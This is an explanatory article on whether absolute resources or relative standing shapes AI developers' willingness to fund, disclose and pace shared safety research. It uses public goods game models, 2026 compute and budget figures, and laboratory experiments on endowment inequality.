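# How Unequal Compute and Funding Affect Cooperation on Shared AI Safety Research

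## What is shared on AI safety, and how unequal the participants are

AI safety research is technical work on preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, study whether models pursue the goals their developers intended, and build methods for monitoring and controlling them. The companies that develop the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of this work. Government institutes, nonprofit evaluators and universities also take part. Shared safety research consists of the results, tools, data and funding that participants make available to one another, including to rivals.

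Many findings would be useful to everyone, since the leading models have similar designs and tend to fail in similar ways. But the largest companies spend billions of dollars a quarter on compute, the computing power for training, running and studying AI models, while nonprofits that test those models have run on a few million dollars a year. It is not obvious whether a participant's willingness to cooperate depends more on how much it has or on how much it has compared with the others. Someone who designs a cost-sharing scheme around the wrong measure may ask the wrong participants to pay.

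### Paying, disclosing and holding back

Cooperation on safety takes several forms, and inequality may affect them differently. The most familiar is funding shared research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI act as intended. OpenAI added £5.6 million and Microsoft also gave support, bringing the fund to over £27 million for some 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Companies also contribute in kind. METR, a US nonprofit that tests advanced models, reports that AI companies have given it access to their models and free usage for its evaluations and research. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to a British laboratory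 that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Companies provide credits as computing capacity rather than cash, so the face value probably overstates what they give up.

Disclosure is different because participants share know-how: methods, reports of incidents, or access to a model and the people who built it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic may ask for the removal of only a few kinds of information, including customer data and details of model architecture. Architecture is where safety knowledge begins to overlap with trade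 secrets. This kind of disclosure takes little money, and the risk to the company is in what competitors, regulators or the public may learn.

Restraint means testing a model for longer before release or slowing its development. Pacing, which holds development to the speed at which safety work advances, is the most demanding version, and the leading companies held talks about it in 2026. The direct cost of testing is small. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay from late 2025, estimated that a large developer could replicate the work of two independent evaluators for about $25 million, at most 0.1% of the likely $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train OpenAI's next major model. People who had worked at AI laboratories suggested to the blogger a figure of about 1%, because most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and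 delay. Both figures are rough guesses, but the second rightly takes delay into account. A month's delay may do little harm to a company with no close rival, but a great deal to one whose rival is a month behind.

A small developer may be unable to match a £5.6 million gift but still able to publish a useful method as cheaply as a large developer can. How much it loses by waiting depends on who else is competing.

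### Safety research as a public good

A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone in a group, including those who did not pay for it. A published method for catching models that conceal their mistakes is also a public good, because any developer can read it and one developer's use doesn't limit another's. If the method prevents a major accident, even companies that ignored it benefit, since they avoid the backlash and emergency rules that would have followed. Developers are therefore tempted to free ride, meaning to benefit from the method while others pay for it.

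Safety research fits this definition only in part, because a safety method can also make a product better. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, came partly out of safety research and helped turn erratic text predictors into chatbots that people pay for. Developers therefore have commercial reasons both to do this kind of work and to keep it from competitors.

Even a free result may be useful only to participants with enough compute. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is free to download. But its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup for running it lists 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which summarizes a report by the software nonprofit Mozilla. A safety team that wants to study the internal workings of such a model needs comparable hardware.

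Economists study free riding with an experiment, the public goods game. Each player receives an endowment, an amount of money to divide between a private account and a common one. Every unit that anyone puts in the common account pays m units to every player, whether or not that player contributed. The quantity m is the marginal return. With e for a player's endowment and c for the same player's contribution, the player ends the round with

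payoff = e − c + m × (total contributed by all players).

A dilemma arises when m is less than 1 but greater than 1 divided by the number of players. Each unit contributed then returns less than one unit to the contributor but more than one unit to the group, because every player receives m.

Suppose Ana has 30, Ben has 20 and Cleo has 10, and m is 0.5. Ana contributes 12, Ben contributes 8 and Cleo contributes nothing. The common account holds 20, so each player receives 10 from it. Ana finishes with 30 − 12 + 10 = 28, Ben with 20 − 8 + 10 = 22, and Cleo with 10 + 10 = 20. Ana gave more money than Ben, but both had a contribution rate (the share of the endowment that a player gives) of 40%. If Cleo had matched their rate by giving 4, the account would have held 24 and paid 12 to each player, leaving Ana with 30, Ben with 24 and Cleo with 18. Her contribution would have raised the group's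 total by 2 but left her with 2 less.

When endowments are unequal, full cooperation may not benefit everyone. If all three players contribute everything, the account holds 60 and each receives 30. Cleo triples her money, Ben gains 10, and Ana ends where she started. In general, a player gains from full cooperation only if her share of the total endowment is smaller than m. Ana's share is one half, which equals m, so if she were slightly richer, she would lose money under full cooperation.

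Applied to AI, the private account represents a developer's spending on its own models and products, and the common account represents spending on shared safety research. Work that also improves the contributor's product earns an additional private return, b, on each unit. When m + b exceeds 1, each unit returns more to the contributor than it costs, so the dilemma disappears for that kind of work. The game is a good model of paying into a common fund. It is a poorer model of disclosure, where the main sacrifice is not financial, and an even poorer model of restraint, because the payoff includes no reward for being ahead.

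### Absolute resources and relative standing

Absolute resources are how much compute or money a participant has. Relative standing is how those resources compare with the others', and researchers can measure it as a rank, a share of the total or a gap. The two tend to change together, since a company that doubles its budget usually overtakes another. To separate them, researchers need a case in which only one changes.

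Take two invented laboratories, Alder with a budget of $10 billion and Birch with $2 billion.

| | At the start | Both budgets double | Only Birch's budget doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's budget | $10bn | $20bn | $10bn |
| Birch's budget | $2bn | $4bn | $4bn |
| Alder's rank | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Alder's share of the total | 83% | 83% | 71% |
| Gap in dollars | $8bn | $16bn | $6bn |

When both budgets double, each laboratory's absolute resources grow but its rank and share stay the same, so if Alder then gives more to shared research, a change in rank or share cannot be the reason. When only Birch's budget doubles, Alder has the same money but a smaller share, so any change in Alder's behavior must come from the comparison with Birch or from what Birch now does.

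The dollar gap is an awkward measure because it doubles when both budgets double, even though the ratio between them stays at five to one. An experiment that finds people respond to a gap in money therefore does not show that they respond to relative standing alone.

### The size of the differences in 2026

For the leading developers the best public figures on compute come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. It counts in H100-equivalents, which convert every AI chip into a number of Nvidia's H100 chips by comparing how many basic operations each can perform. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose their chips, so the group infers the totals from power capacity and spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

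| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that nobody outside the two companies can be confident which was ahead. Any argument from these data that depends on their rank is therefore uncertain. The growth in absolute resources is much clearer. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, and the company has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

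Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI's proportional lead is therefore shrinking. This is a less tidy version of the invented case of Alder and Birch, since both budgets are rising but at different speeds.

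Smaller developers spend far less than these companies. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) reproduces Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent much less, even when their part-year figures are scaled up to twelve months. All three spent more than half of their budgets on compute, so they differ much more in budget size than in how they divide it. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earned about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Investment has narrowed the gap somewhat. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reportedly raised more than $7 billion in one round, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). That is still less than Anthropic's compute cost for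 the third quarter.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use from cloud companies. Anthropic rents from Google, the parent of a direct competitor, and from SpaceX, which also has its own AI laboratory. A developer's absolute resources may thus depend partly on the goodwill of its rivals, unlike those of a player in a standard public goods game.

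Governments work with far smaller sums. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million but did not say over how many years. AISI says it tests leading models before their release, conducts its own research and has funded more than £15 million in grants.

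The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The two official budgets suggest a funding ratio closer to eight, at $1.30 to the pound. By either estimate, the United States has the most compute but the smaller institute.

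Independent evaluators have been smaller again. Astral Codex Ten put METR's yearly budget at about $5 million and that of Apollo Research, a similar nonprofit, at $15 million. METR has since outgrown that estimate. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million raised over six months, which is less than one day of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute. Money is not the only limit, though. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organization struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

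Differences in capability are smaller than differences in money. The capability gap is usually measured by the lag between the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, and the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its combined index of capability tests. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka uses a single index and finds when a closed model first matched the best open one. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reported that this lag was 93 days on December 3, 2026.

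The measured lag depends on the choice of test. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen, so the shorter figures may understate the lag.

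Even the longer estimates of the lag are hard to reconcile with the difference in compute. Astral Codex Ten estimated in late 2025 that the United States had about ten times China's compute and that this advantage amounted to a lead of one to two years. If the lag is really four to ten months, either know-how spreads quickly between rivals or compute provides less of a lead than the essay assumed. A company can therefore be far behind in resources and close behind in capability, so a claim about how "the weaker participant" will behave has to specify whether that participant is weaker in resources or in capability.

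## Working out what each explanation predicts

If the richest laboratory gives the most to shared safety research, at least two explanations fit. It may give more because it has more to give, in which case its absolute resources matter. Or its lead may be so large that helping a rival barely threatens it, in which case its relative standing matters. An observer can tell these explanations apart only where they predict different behavior, and there are fewer such cases than one might expect.

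A public goods game with a fixed marginal return, m, cannot show how budgets matter. Hariskos, Neitzel and Sääksvuori (2023), in *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality*, note that players who care only about money contribute nothing when m is below 1. This is true whether the endowment is 10 or 10 million. Budgets begin to matter when returns diminish, which is also more realistic, because the tenth study of a problem usually adds less than the first, as does the tenth billion a laboratory spends on its own products.

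### What a laboratory can afford

Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two invented laboratories, now have 120 units of money between them. Each values its own private spending, x, and the total amount of shared research, G, according to

payoff = ln(x) + ln(G),

where ln is the natural logarithm, a function that rises ever more slowly. Neither laboratory minds how rich the other is or which of them paid for the research.

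One more unit of private spending adds about 1/x to the payoff, and one more unit of research adds about 1/G. A laboratory therefore moves money into research until x equals G. If both contribute, Alder's private spending, Birch's private spending and the shared research must all be equal, so the 120 splits into three parts of 40.

| Budgets (Alder/Birch) | Alder gives | Birch gives | Shared research | Alder keeps | Birch keeps |
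|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/60 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 70/50 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 80/40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 100/20 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

For any division between 60/60 and 80/40, the laboratories together produce 40 units of research and keep 40 units each. At 100/20, Birch has so little that it values its own spending more than additional research, so it contributes nothing. Alder splits its 100 evenly between research and its own spending, so research rises to 50, all of it from Alder.

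Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that the constant total is no accident of these numbers. The result is known as the neutrality theorem: moving money among people who all contribute to a single public good does not change how much of the good they provide. The proof is short. Each contributor balances private spending against the public good, so at given prices its private spending depends only on G. Adding up everyone's budgets gives

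total money − G = the sum of everyone's private spending,

and every term on the right depends only on G. The equation contains total money but no individual budget, so G cannot depend on who holds the money. In the example it reads 120 − G = G + G, which gives 40.

A transfer can leave total research funding unchanged even when the laboratories have different preferences. Suppose Birch cares twice as much about research, with payoff ln(x) + 2 ln(G), so that it keeps an amount equal to half of G. Then 120 − G = G + G/2, and G is 48. With budgets of 60/60, Alder gives 12 and Birch gives 36. If 10 units move from Birch to the less committed Alder, Alder gives 22 and Birch gives 26. The total is still 48 because each laboratory changes its gift by the amount it gained or lost.

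The last row of the table shows the theorem's limit. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, found that small transfers among contributors leave the total unchanged, while larger ones change who contributes and therefore the total. Warr's version holds only if everyone who gains or loses money was already contributing and nobody loses more than they contributed.

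On this account, inequality does not reduce the amount of shared research and, when extreme, increases it. The poorer laboratory may still be worse off. Because ln(x) + ln(G) equals ln(x × G), a laboratory is better off when its private spending multiplied by the shared research is higher. Birch's product falls from 1,600 at 80/40 to 1,000 at 100/20. The amount of research is also below the ideal in all these examples. A unit of research is worth x/G units of private money to each laboratory, so the two would gain jointly from more of it until G equaled their combined private spending, at 60. Each stops earlier because it ignores the other's benefit.

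In larger groups, more inequality can benefit even those who lose money. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) reviews work showing that a transfer from people who do not contribute to one who does can leave everybody better off. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, Alder has 80 units and three small laboratories have 36 each. Only Alder contributes, giving 40. If each small laboratory transfers 2 units to Alder, Alder has 86, contributes 43 and keeps 43. Each small laboratory's private spending falls from 36 to 34, but the research it can use rises from 40 to 43, so the product of the two rises from 1,440 to 1,462. A single laboratory's 2 units would add only 1 to research, so none would make the transfer alone and the three would need an agreement.

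The same reasoning limits what an outside funder can achieve. If a government taxes the two laboratories 10 each at 60/60 and spends the 20 on research, each cuts its own gift by 10 and the total stays at 40. If the 20 comes from outside the group, each laboratory still cuts its gift from 20 to about 13, so research rises by only about 7. A funder who assumes that companies will keep giving the same amount would overestimate its effect threefold.

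Several features of AI research make the theorem less applicable. Developers may value their own contributions apart from the total, because publishing attracts staff or improves a product. Economists call the pleasure people take in their own gift a warm glow. Faias and colleagues report that with such motives, a transfer raises the total only if the recipient cares more than the payer about the total relative to their own gift. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality can also fail when contributors take into account how their spending moves prices, and the largest developers buy enough chips to affect prices.

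Safety research also includes more than one public good. If Alder pays only for tests of dangerous abilities and Birch only for work on models' internal mechanisms, a transfer between them shifts money from one subject to the other. A third laboratory that funds both could undo the shift by moving its own money, but such a laboratory may not exist for every pair of subjects. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment with a single public good, in which redistribution left the group total unchanged, though individuals adjusted by less than the theorem requires.

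Absolute resources can still change the contribution rate, for example if each laboratory must first spend 20 to stay in business, so that only spending above 20 counts in the logarithm. The rate is then 22% when the budgets are 60 each and 28% when they are 120 each. Without that requirement, these payoffs imply that each laboratory gives a third of its budget in both cases, which is 20 out of 60 or 40 out of 120. A laboratory struggling to survive would therefore give a smaller share even if it were indifferent to its rivals.

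### Why the largest member pays more

In the last two rows of the table, Alder pays the whole cost. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) found the same tendency in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, when they asked why the United States paid so much of the cost of NATO. They imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which can buy defense at the same price. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy, say, 10 units and Little Atlantis 4. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis's 10 units protect both countries, so Little Atlantis already has more defense than it would have bought alone and buys none.

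This version leaves out that a country becomes less willing to spend more on defense when it has already spent a lot. With that included, Little Atlantis may pay something, but still less than its proportional share. Suppose Big Atlantis is twice the size, with the same income per person, and pays twice as much. Both countries enjoy the same total defense, but one more unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because it protects twice as many people. So either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less. The same happens with the 70/50 budgets, where Alder has 58% of the money and pays for 75% of the research.

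Buchholz, Cornes and Peters connect this outcome to Warr's theorem and describe it as the "exploitation of the rich by the poor countries". In a 2004 paper, they also find that when incomes are not too unequal, everyone is more likely to prefer a scheme that charges each member according to its benefit. With the payoffs above, such a scheme takes half of each budget and produces 60 units of research. At 60/60, both laboratories gain. At 80/40, Birch would keep 20 instead of 40 and its product would fall from 1,600 to 1,200, so it would prefer to let Alder pay.

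Olson and Zeckhauser define the larger member as the one that puts the higher absolute value on the shared good, whether because it is richer or because it is more exposed to the danger. In AI, the largest member in this sense would be whoever has the most to lose from a serious accident. That is often the richest developer, but a rich company that thinks accidents are unlikely would be a small member, and a government responsible for public safety could be a large one despite its modest research budget.

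They name two conditions under which members share the burden more evenly. One is an emergency in which they spend any additional resources on the common good, as when Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American forces grew. The other is private benefit, as when Portugal raised troops to hold Angola for its own purposes and may have strengthened NATO in doing so. They conclude that allies who distrust one another may field larger forces, because each is also arming for itself.

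Safety work that improves the developer's own product is the AI equivalent of Portugal's troops, and it should lead smaller laboratories to contribute more than the theory otherwise implies. The conclusion about distrust applies less well to AI, because a soldier deters a common enemy even if the allies quarrel, but a safety method that a suspicious laboratory keeps secret does little for the others.

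Size does not bring bargaining power either. A large member that threatens to withdraw would lose more than a small one by carrying out the threat, and would gain little if the threat worked, because a small partner can add only a little. Zeckhauser later pointed to OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, in which Saudi Arabia had to make disproportionately deep cuts in production to keep prices high. This reasoning assumes that the large member values the shared good enough to provide it anyway and does not mind who else benefits.

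### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Many political scientists reject the assumption that participants don't mind who else benefits, at least for states. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) defends the realist view that states must worry about one another's strength because they have no government above them. A state may therefore refuse an arrangement that would make it richer because its partner would gain more. Competing laboratories could be concerned about relative gains in the same way.

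A simple version subtracts part of the rival's payoff from one's own:

value to Alder = Alder's payoff − k × Birch's payoff.

The number k measures how much Alder minds Birch's success. If k is 0, Alder cares only about its own result, and if k is 1, it cares only about the difference between its result and Birch's.

Suppose that a unit spent on shared research returns R to Alder and S to Birch. Alder's own payoff changes by R − 1 and Birch's by S, so Alder contributes only if

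R − 1 > k × S.

Suppose the research returns 1.3 to each laboratory for every 1 that Alder contributes. There is then no public goods dilemma, because Alder profits even if Birch contributes nothing. Alder still refuses unless k is below 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23, so a mild dislike of the rival's success is enough to stop a project that would make both better off. If the work also reveals know-how worth 2 to Birch, Birch gains 3.3 in all, and k must be below about 0.09. If instead 0.4 of Alder's 1.3 comes from improvements to its own product that Birch cannot copy, Birch gains only 0.9, and Alder contributes as long as k is below 0.33.

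Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, examined Grieco's own formula, which subtracts k times the gap between the payoffs from the state's own payoff and so gives a slightly different threshold, 0.3 in the example. Lieshout pointed out that the formula permits more cooperation than Grieco's argument does. A state that expects 25 while its partner expects 60 should refuse on Grieco's rule, because the partner gains more. But with k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts. Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what happens without an agreement. A state facing destruction will ally with a partner even if that partner gains far more. For laboratories, the equivalent would be an accident serious enough to halt the whole industry.

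The condition R − 1 > k × S does not depend on budget, so Alder makes the same decision whether it has $2 billion or $10 billion, and whether Birch is just behind or far behind. A fixed k applies equally in equal groups, so it cannot explain why unequal groups in particular fail to cooperate, though people often use relative gains to explain this. If the returns R and S stay the same, the gap affects Alder's decision only if k changes with it.

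Lieshout argues that when one state is much stronger than another, a small gain by the weaker one threatens neither. As their strengths converge, each becomes more likely to see the other's gain as a danger, especially if it cannot predict what the other will do. Lieshout writes the value of cooperation as a weighted average of a state's own payoff, with weight λ, and the difference between the two payoffs, with weight k = 1 − λ. As the difference in power grows, λ approaches 1.

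An invented rule shows the consequences. Let k be half of the smaller budget divided by the larger.

| Budgets (Alder/Birch) | k | Does Alder share research that returns 1.3 to each? |
|---|---|---|
| 60/60 | 0.50 | No |
| 80/40 | 0.25 | No |
| 100/20 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 200/40 | 0.10 | Yes |

Under this rule, Alder shares when it is far ahead and stops when Birch's budget passes about 46% of Alder's. Doubling both budgets does not affect this decision. If k depended on the gap in dollars instead, doubling both budgets would make Alder more willing to share, and an observer could easily mistake this for an effect of absolute wealth. The relevant gap may be in capability rather than money. Leading developers differ far more in compute than in capability, so k could be high between laboratories with very different budgets if their models are only months apart.

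The rule is a guess about direction, and the opposite may hold for the weaker side. A laboratory far behind may mind each new advantage of the leader more because it fears never catching up. The number of competitors matters too. In the international relations debate, Snidal (1991) argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that relative gains obstruct cooperation much less when there are more than two competitors.

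### When the richer side dislikes being ahead

Not every comparison with others discourages giving. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people dislike unequal outcomes, including outcomes that favor them. For two participants, their formula is

value to Alder = Alder's payoff − α × (the amount by which Alder is behind) − β × (the amount by which Alder is ahead).

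One of the two amounts is always zero. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β. They also assume that β lies between 0 and 1. With more participants, each penalty is an average over all the others.

In the linear public goods game with budgets of 80 for Alder and 40 for Birch and a marginal return of 0.7, Alder loses 0.3 on each unit it gives. Both laboratories receive the same amount from the common account, so each unit Alder gives narrows the gap between their payoffs by 1. Alder gains β from the smaller gap, so it gives if β is above 0.3. It continues until it has given 40, when both end the round with 68. Birch gives nothing because it is behind, and giving would lose it money and widen the gap.

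Richer participants should therefore contribute more, and a larger share of what they have. Buckley and Croson (2006) derived their hypotheses for public goods games with unequal incomes from models of inequality aversion and a model of altruism.

Birch may also give if Alder gives more. If Alder gave 50, Birch would end up ahead by 10 and, with a β above 0.3, would give 10 to restore equality. Inequality aversion therefore leads to a form of conditional cooperation, in which people give when others do.

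Someone who dislikes being ahead has a negative k when ahead, because they welcome the other's gains. Someone who is behind has a positive k, equal to α/(1 + α). A trailing laboratory with α above 0.3 would refuse even research that returns 1.3 to each laboratory. Relative standing matters here through rank, so the same participant gives when it leads and holds back when it trails.

Fehr and Schmidt's idea concerns people, and a company probably wouldn't pay to let a competitor catch up, since its investors would object. A government dealing with poorer allies, or researchers with a say in what their laboratory publishes, may come closer to behaving as the idea predicts.

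People may also compare contributions instead of final payoffs. Hariskos and colleagues distinguish two fairness rules, contributing equal amounts and contributing equal shares of the endowment, and assume that players lose satisfaction when they depart from the rule they favor. They conjecture that richer players prefer equal amounts and poorer players prefer equal shares, because each group contributes less under the rule it prefers.

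The disagreement can gradually reduce cooperation even when both sides believe they are being fair. Suppose Birch has a budget of 40 and gives 10. Alder, with a budget of 80, matches the amount and gives 10, which is one eighth of its budget. Birch then matches that share and gives 5. Alder matches the amount again and gives 5, which is one sixteenth of its budget, so Birch goes down to 2.5.

### Where the predictions differ

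The table below starts from budgets of 70/50 and makes three changes, one at a time. In the first row, both laboratories have the logarithmic payoffs. In the last row, they play the linear game with a marginal return of 0.7. Alder has a β above 0.3 in that row and gives just enough to equalize payoffs. The rows on relative gains show only whether Alder becomes more or less willing to share.

| What Alder cares about | Both budgets double (140/100) | Birch loses 10 to Alder (80/40) | Only Birch grows richer (70/70) |
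|---|---|---|---|
| Its own spending and the total research | Alder's gift rises from 30 to 60 and Birch's from 10 to 20; the rates stay the same | Alder's gift rises from 30 to 40 and Birch's falls from 10 to 0; the total stays at 40 | Alder's gift falls from 30 to 23; Birch's rises from 10 to 23 |
| Birch's gains, with a fixed k | No change | No change | No change |
| Birch's gains, with k higher when budgets are close | No change if k follows the ratio of budgets; more willing if it follows the dollar gap | More willing | Less willing |
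| Unequal payoffs | Gift rises from 20 to 40; the rate stays the same | Gift rises from 20 to 40 | Gift falls from 20 to 0 |

Alder's own budget stays the same in the last column, but a smaller gift there does not by itself show that Alder cares about relative standing. Alder gives less in three of the four rows, including the one in which it is indifferent to Birch's wealth. In that row, Alder cuts back because Birch gives more. With the logarithmic payoffs, a laboratory gives half of the difference between its own budget and what the others give, so a rival's budget affects it only through the rival's gift.

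A cleaner test would raise Birch's budget from 50 to 70 while holding its gift at 10. If Alder cared only about its own spending and the research, it would still give 30. If it disliked unequal payoffs, it would cut its gift to 10, and if it feared being overtaken, it might stop sharing altogether.

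## Testing absolute against relative resources in experiments

Nobody can raise one AI developer's budget while holding the rest of the industry constant, but economists can run similar experiments in the laboratory. They assign endowments at random, so rich and poor players differ on average only in how much money they received. They can also give two players the same amount but vary how much their partners have.

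Most experiments on inequality do not separate the effects of absolute and relative resources. A typical one compares groups in which every member has 50 tokens with groups whose members have 20, 50 and 80. If the player with 80 contributes a smaller share than the players in the equal groups, the reason could be that she has more tokens than they do or that she has more than her partners. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter also needs groups in which everyone has 80.

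### The same endowment among richer and poorer partners

Hargreaves Heap, Ramalingam and Stoddard (2016), in *Endowment inequality in public goods games*, added these groups. They put 210 students at the University of East Anglia into 70 groups of three. Each group stayed together for 20 rounds of a public goods game with a marginal return of 0.5. After each round, players learned their group's total contribution and their own earnings.

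The researchers ran six versions. In three, every member of a group had the same endowment in each round: 20, 50 or 80 tokens. In the other three, the members had 8, 20 and 32 tokens, or 20, 50 and 80, or 32, 80 and 128. Each unequal version had the same group total as one of the equal versions, and its richest member had four times as much as its poorest.

The equal groups test absolute resources alone, because raising everyone's endowment from 20 tokens to 80 leaves nobody richer than the others. These groups contributed 44% of their endowments at 20 tokens, 50% at 50 and 51% at 80. If the endowment had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one between 20 and 80 tokens would arise by chance about 53% of the time (p = 0.533).

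The unequal groups allow the same test, because each member of a 32/80/128 group had four times as much money as the corresponding member of an 8/20/32 group. The poorest members contributed 44% of their money in the smaller version and 43% in the larger one, and the richest contributed 23% and 18%. Quadrupling everyone's money did not clearly change the share they gave.

Their partners' money seems to have mattered more. Players with 80 tokens contributed 51% when their partners also had 80, but 33% when their partners had 20 and 50. The poorer members of the unequal groups behaved much like players with the same endowment in equal groups. Those with 20 tokens contributed 49%, against 44% in equal groups, and those with 50 contributed 50% in both. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues conclude that inequality reduces cooperation because the rich respond to it by contributing a smaller share.

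The evidence for that 18-point drop is mixed. Over all 20 rounds its p-value was 0.164, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the first five rounds the drop was larger, from 63% to 32%, with a p-value of 0.024. The researchers' regression gave an effect of −17 points with a p-value below 0.01. But that figure is the difference between the richest and the middle players in the same unequal groups (50.5% minus 33.1%), so it does not compare the rich with players who had 80 tokens in equal groups. Compared with all the equal groups together, the regression implies a drop of about 15 points.

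Part of the problem is the small sample. Partners influence one another over 20 rounds, so each group counts as one observation, and this comparison has 11 equal and 13 unequal groups. Contribution rates also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. By the usual sample-size formula, an experiment would need about 40 groups of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point drop.

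Some endowments appear at more than one rank across the six versions. The table gives the average contribution rate for each.

| Tokens held | Everyone has the same | Poorest of three | Middle of three | Richest of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44% | 49% | 28% | – |
| 32 | – | 43% | – | 23% |
| 50 | 50% | – | 50% | – |
| 80 | 51% | – | 21% | 33% |

Players with 32 tokens gave 23% of them when they were the richest member of an 8/20/32 group and 43% when they were the poorest member of a 32/80/128 group. Absolute resources cannot explain this difference, because the players had the same amount in both groups. But the group's total changed along with the player's rank, from 60 tokens to 240. The richest player in the first group could receive at most 14 tokens from her partners' contributions, while the poorest player in the second could receive up to 104.

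Rank also predicts behavior imperfectly. Players with 80 tokens gave less as the middle member of a group (21%) than as the richest (33%), the opposite of what we would expect if people gave less as their rank rose.

The figures do count against one measure of relative standing, the gap in money. The gap between the richest and the poorest player was 24 tokens in the smallest unequal version and 96 in the largest. The difference between their contribution rates rose only from 21 points to 25, and it was 16 in the middle version. If relative standing matters here, players seem to respond more to ratios or rank than to the number of tokens separating them.

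The middle players provide the best-controlled comparison in the experiment, although the paper reports it only in a footnote. A middle player had the same endowment as a player in the corresponding equal group and the same one-third share of the same group total. Only the split of money between her two partners differed. Across the three versions, middle players contributed 34%, compared with 48% in the equal groups (p = 0.026). The main finding that inequality left middle players unaffected comes from the 20/50/80 groups. In the other two versions, middle players' contribution rate fell from 44% to 28% and from 51% to 21%.

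The finding about absolute resources also has weaknesses. Martinangeli and Martinsson (2020) found that among equal groups, those with high endowments cooperated more than those with low endowments, and increasingly so over time. They cooperated the most of any groups. The 2016 rates also rose with endowment, from 44% to 51%, and samples of 11 groups could easily miss a real difference of that size. The two experiments had similar results for mixed groups, which Martinangeli and Martinsson found to be the least cooperative because the rich members held back.

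The sums were also small. At 150 tokens to the pound, an endowment of 20 tokens was worth 13 pence a round and one of 128 tokens was worth 85 pence. The game also left out diminishing returns and the cost of staying in business, the two features that make budgets matter in theory, so the result is weak evidence about a small laboratory that might not be able to pay its staff.

### When cooperation costs the richest player money

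The richest players may have held back because full cooperation would have lost them money, a simpler reason than envy or a wish to stay ahead. In all three unequal versions, the richest player had 53% of the tokens, and a player loses money under full cooperation if their share is above the marginal return, which was 50%.

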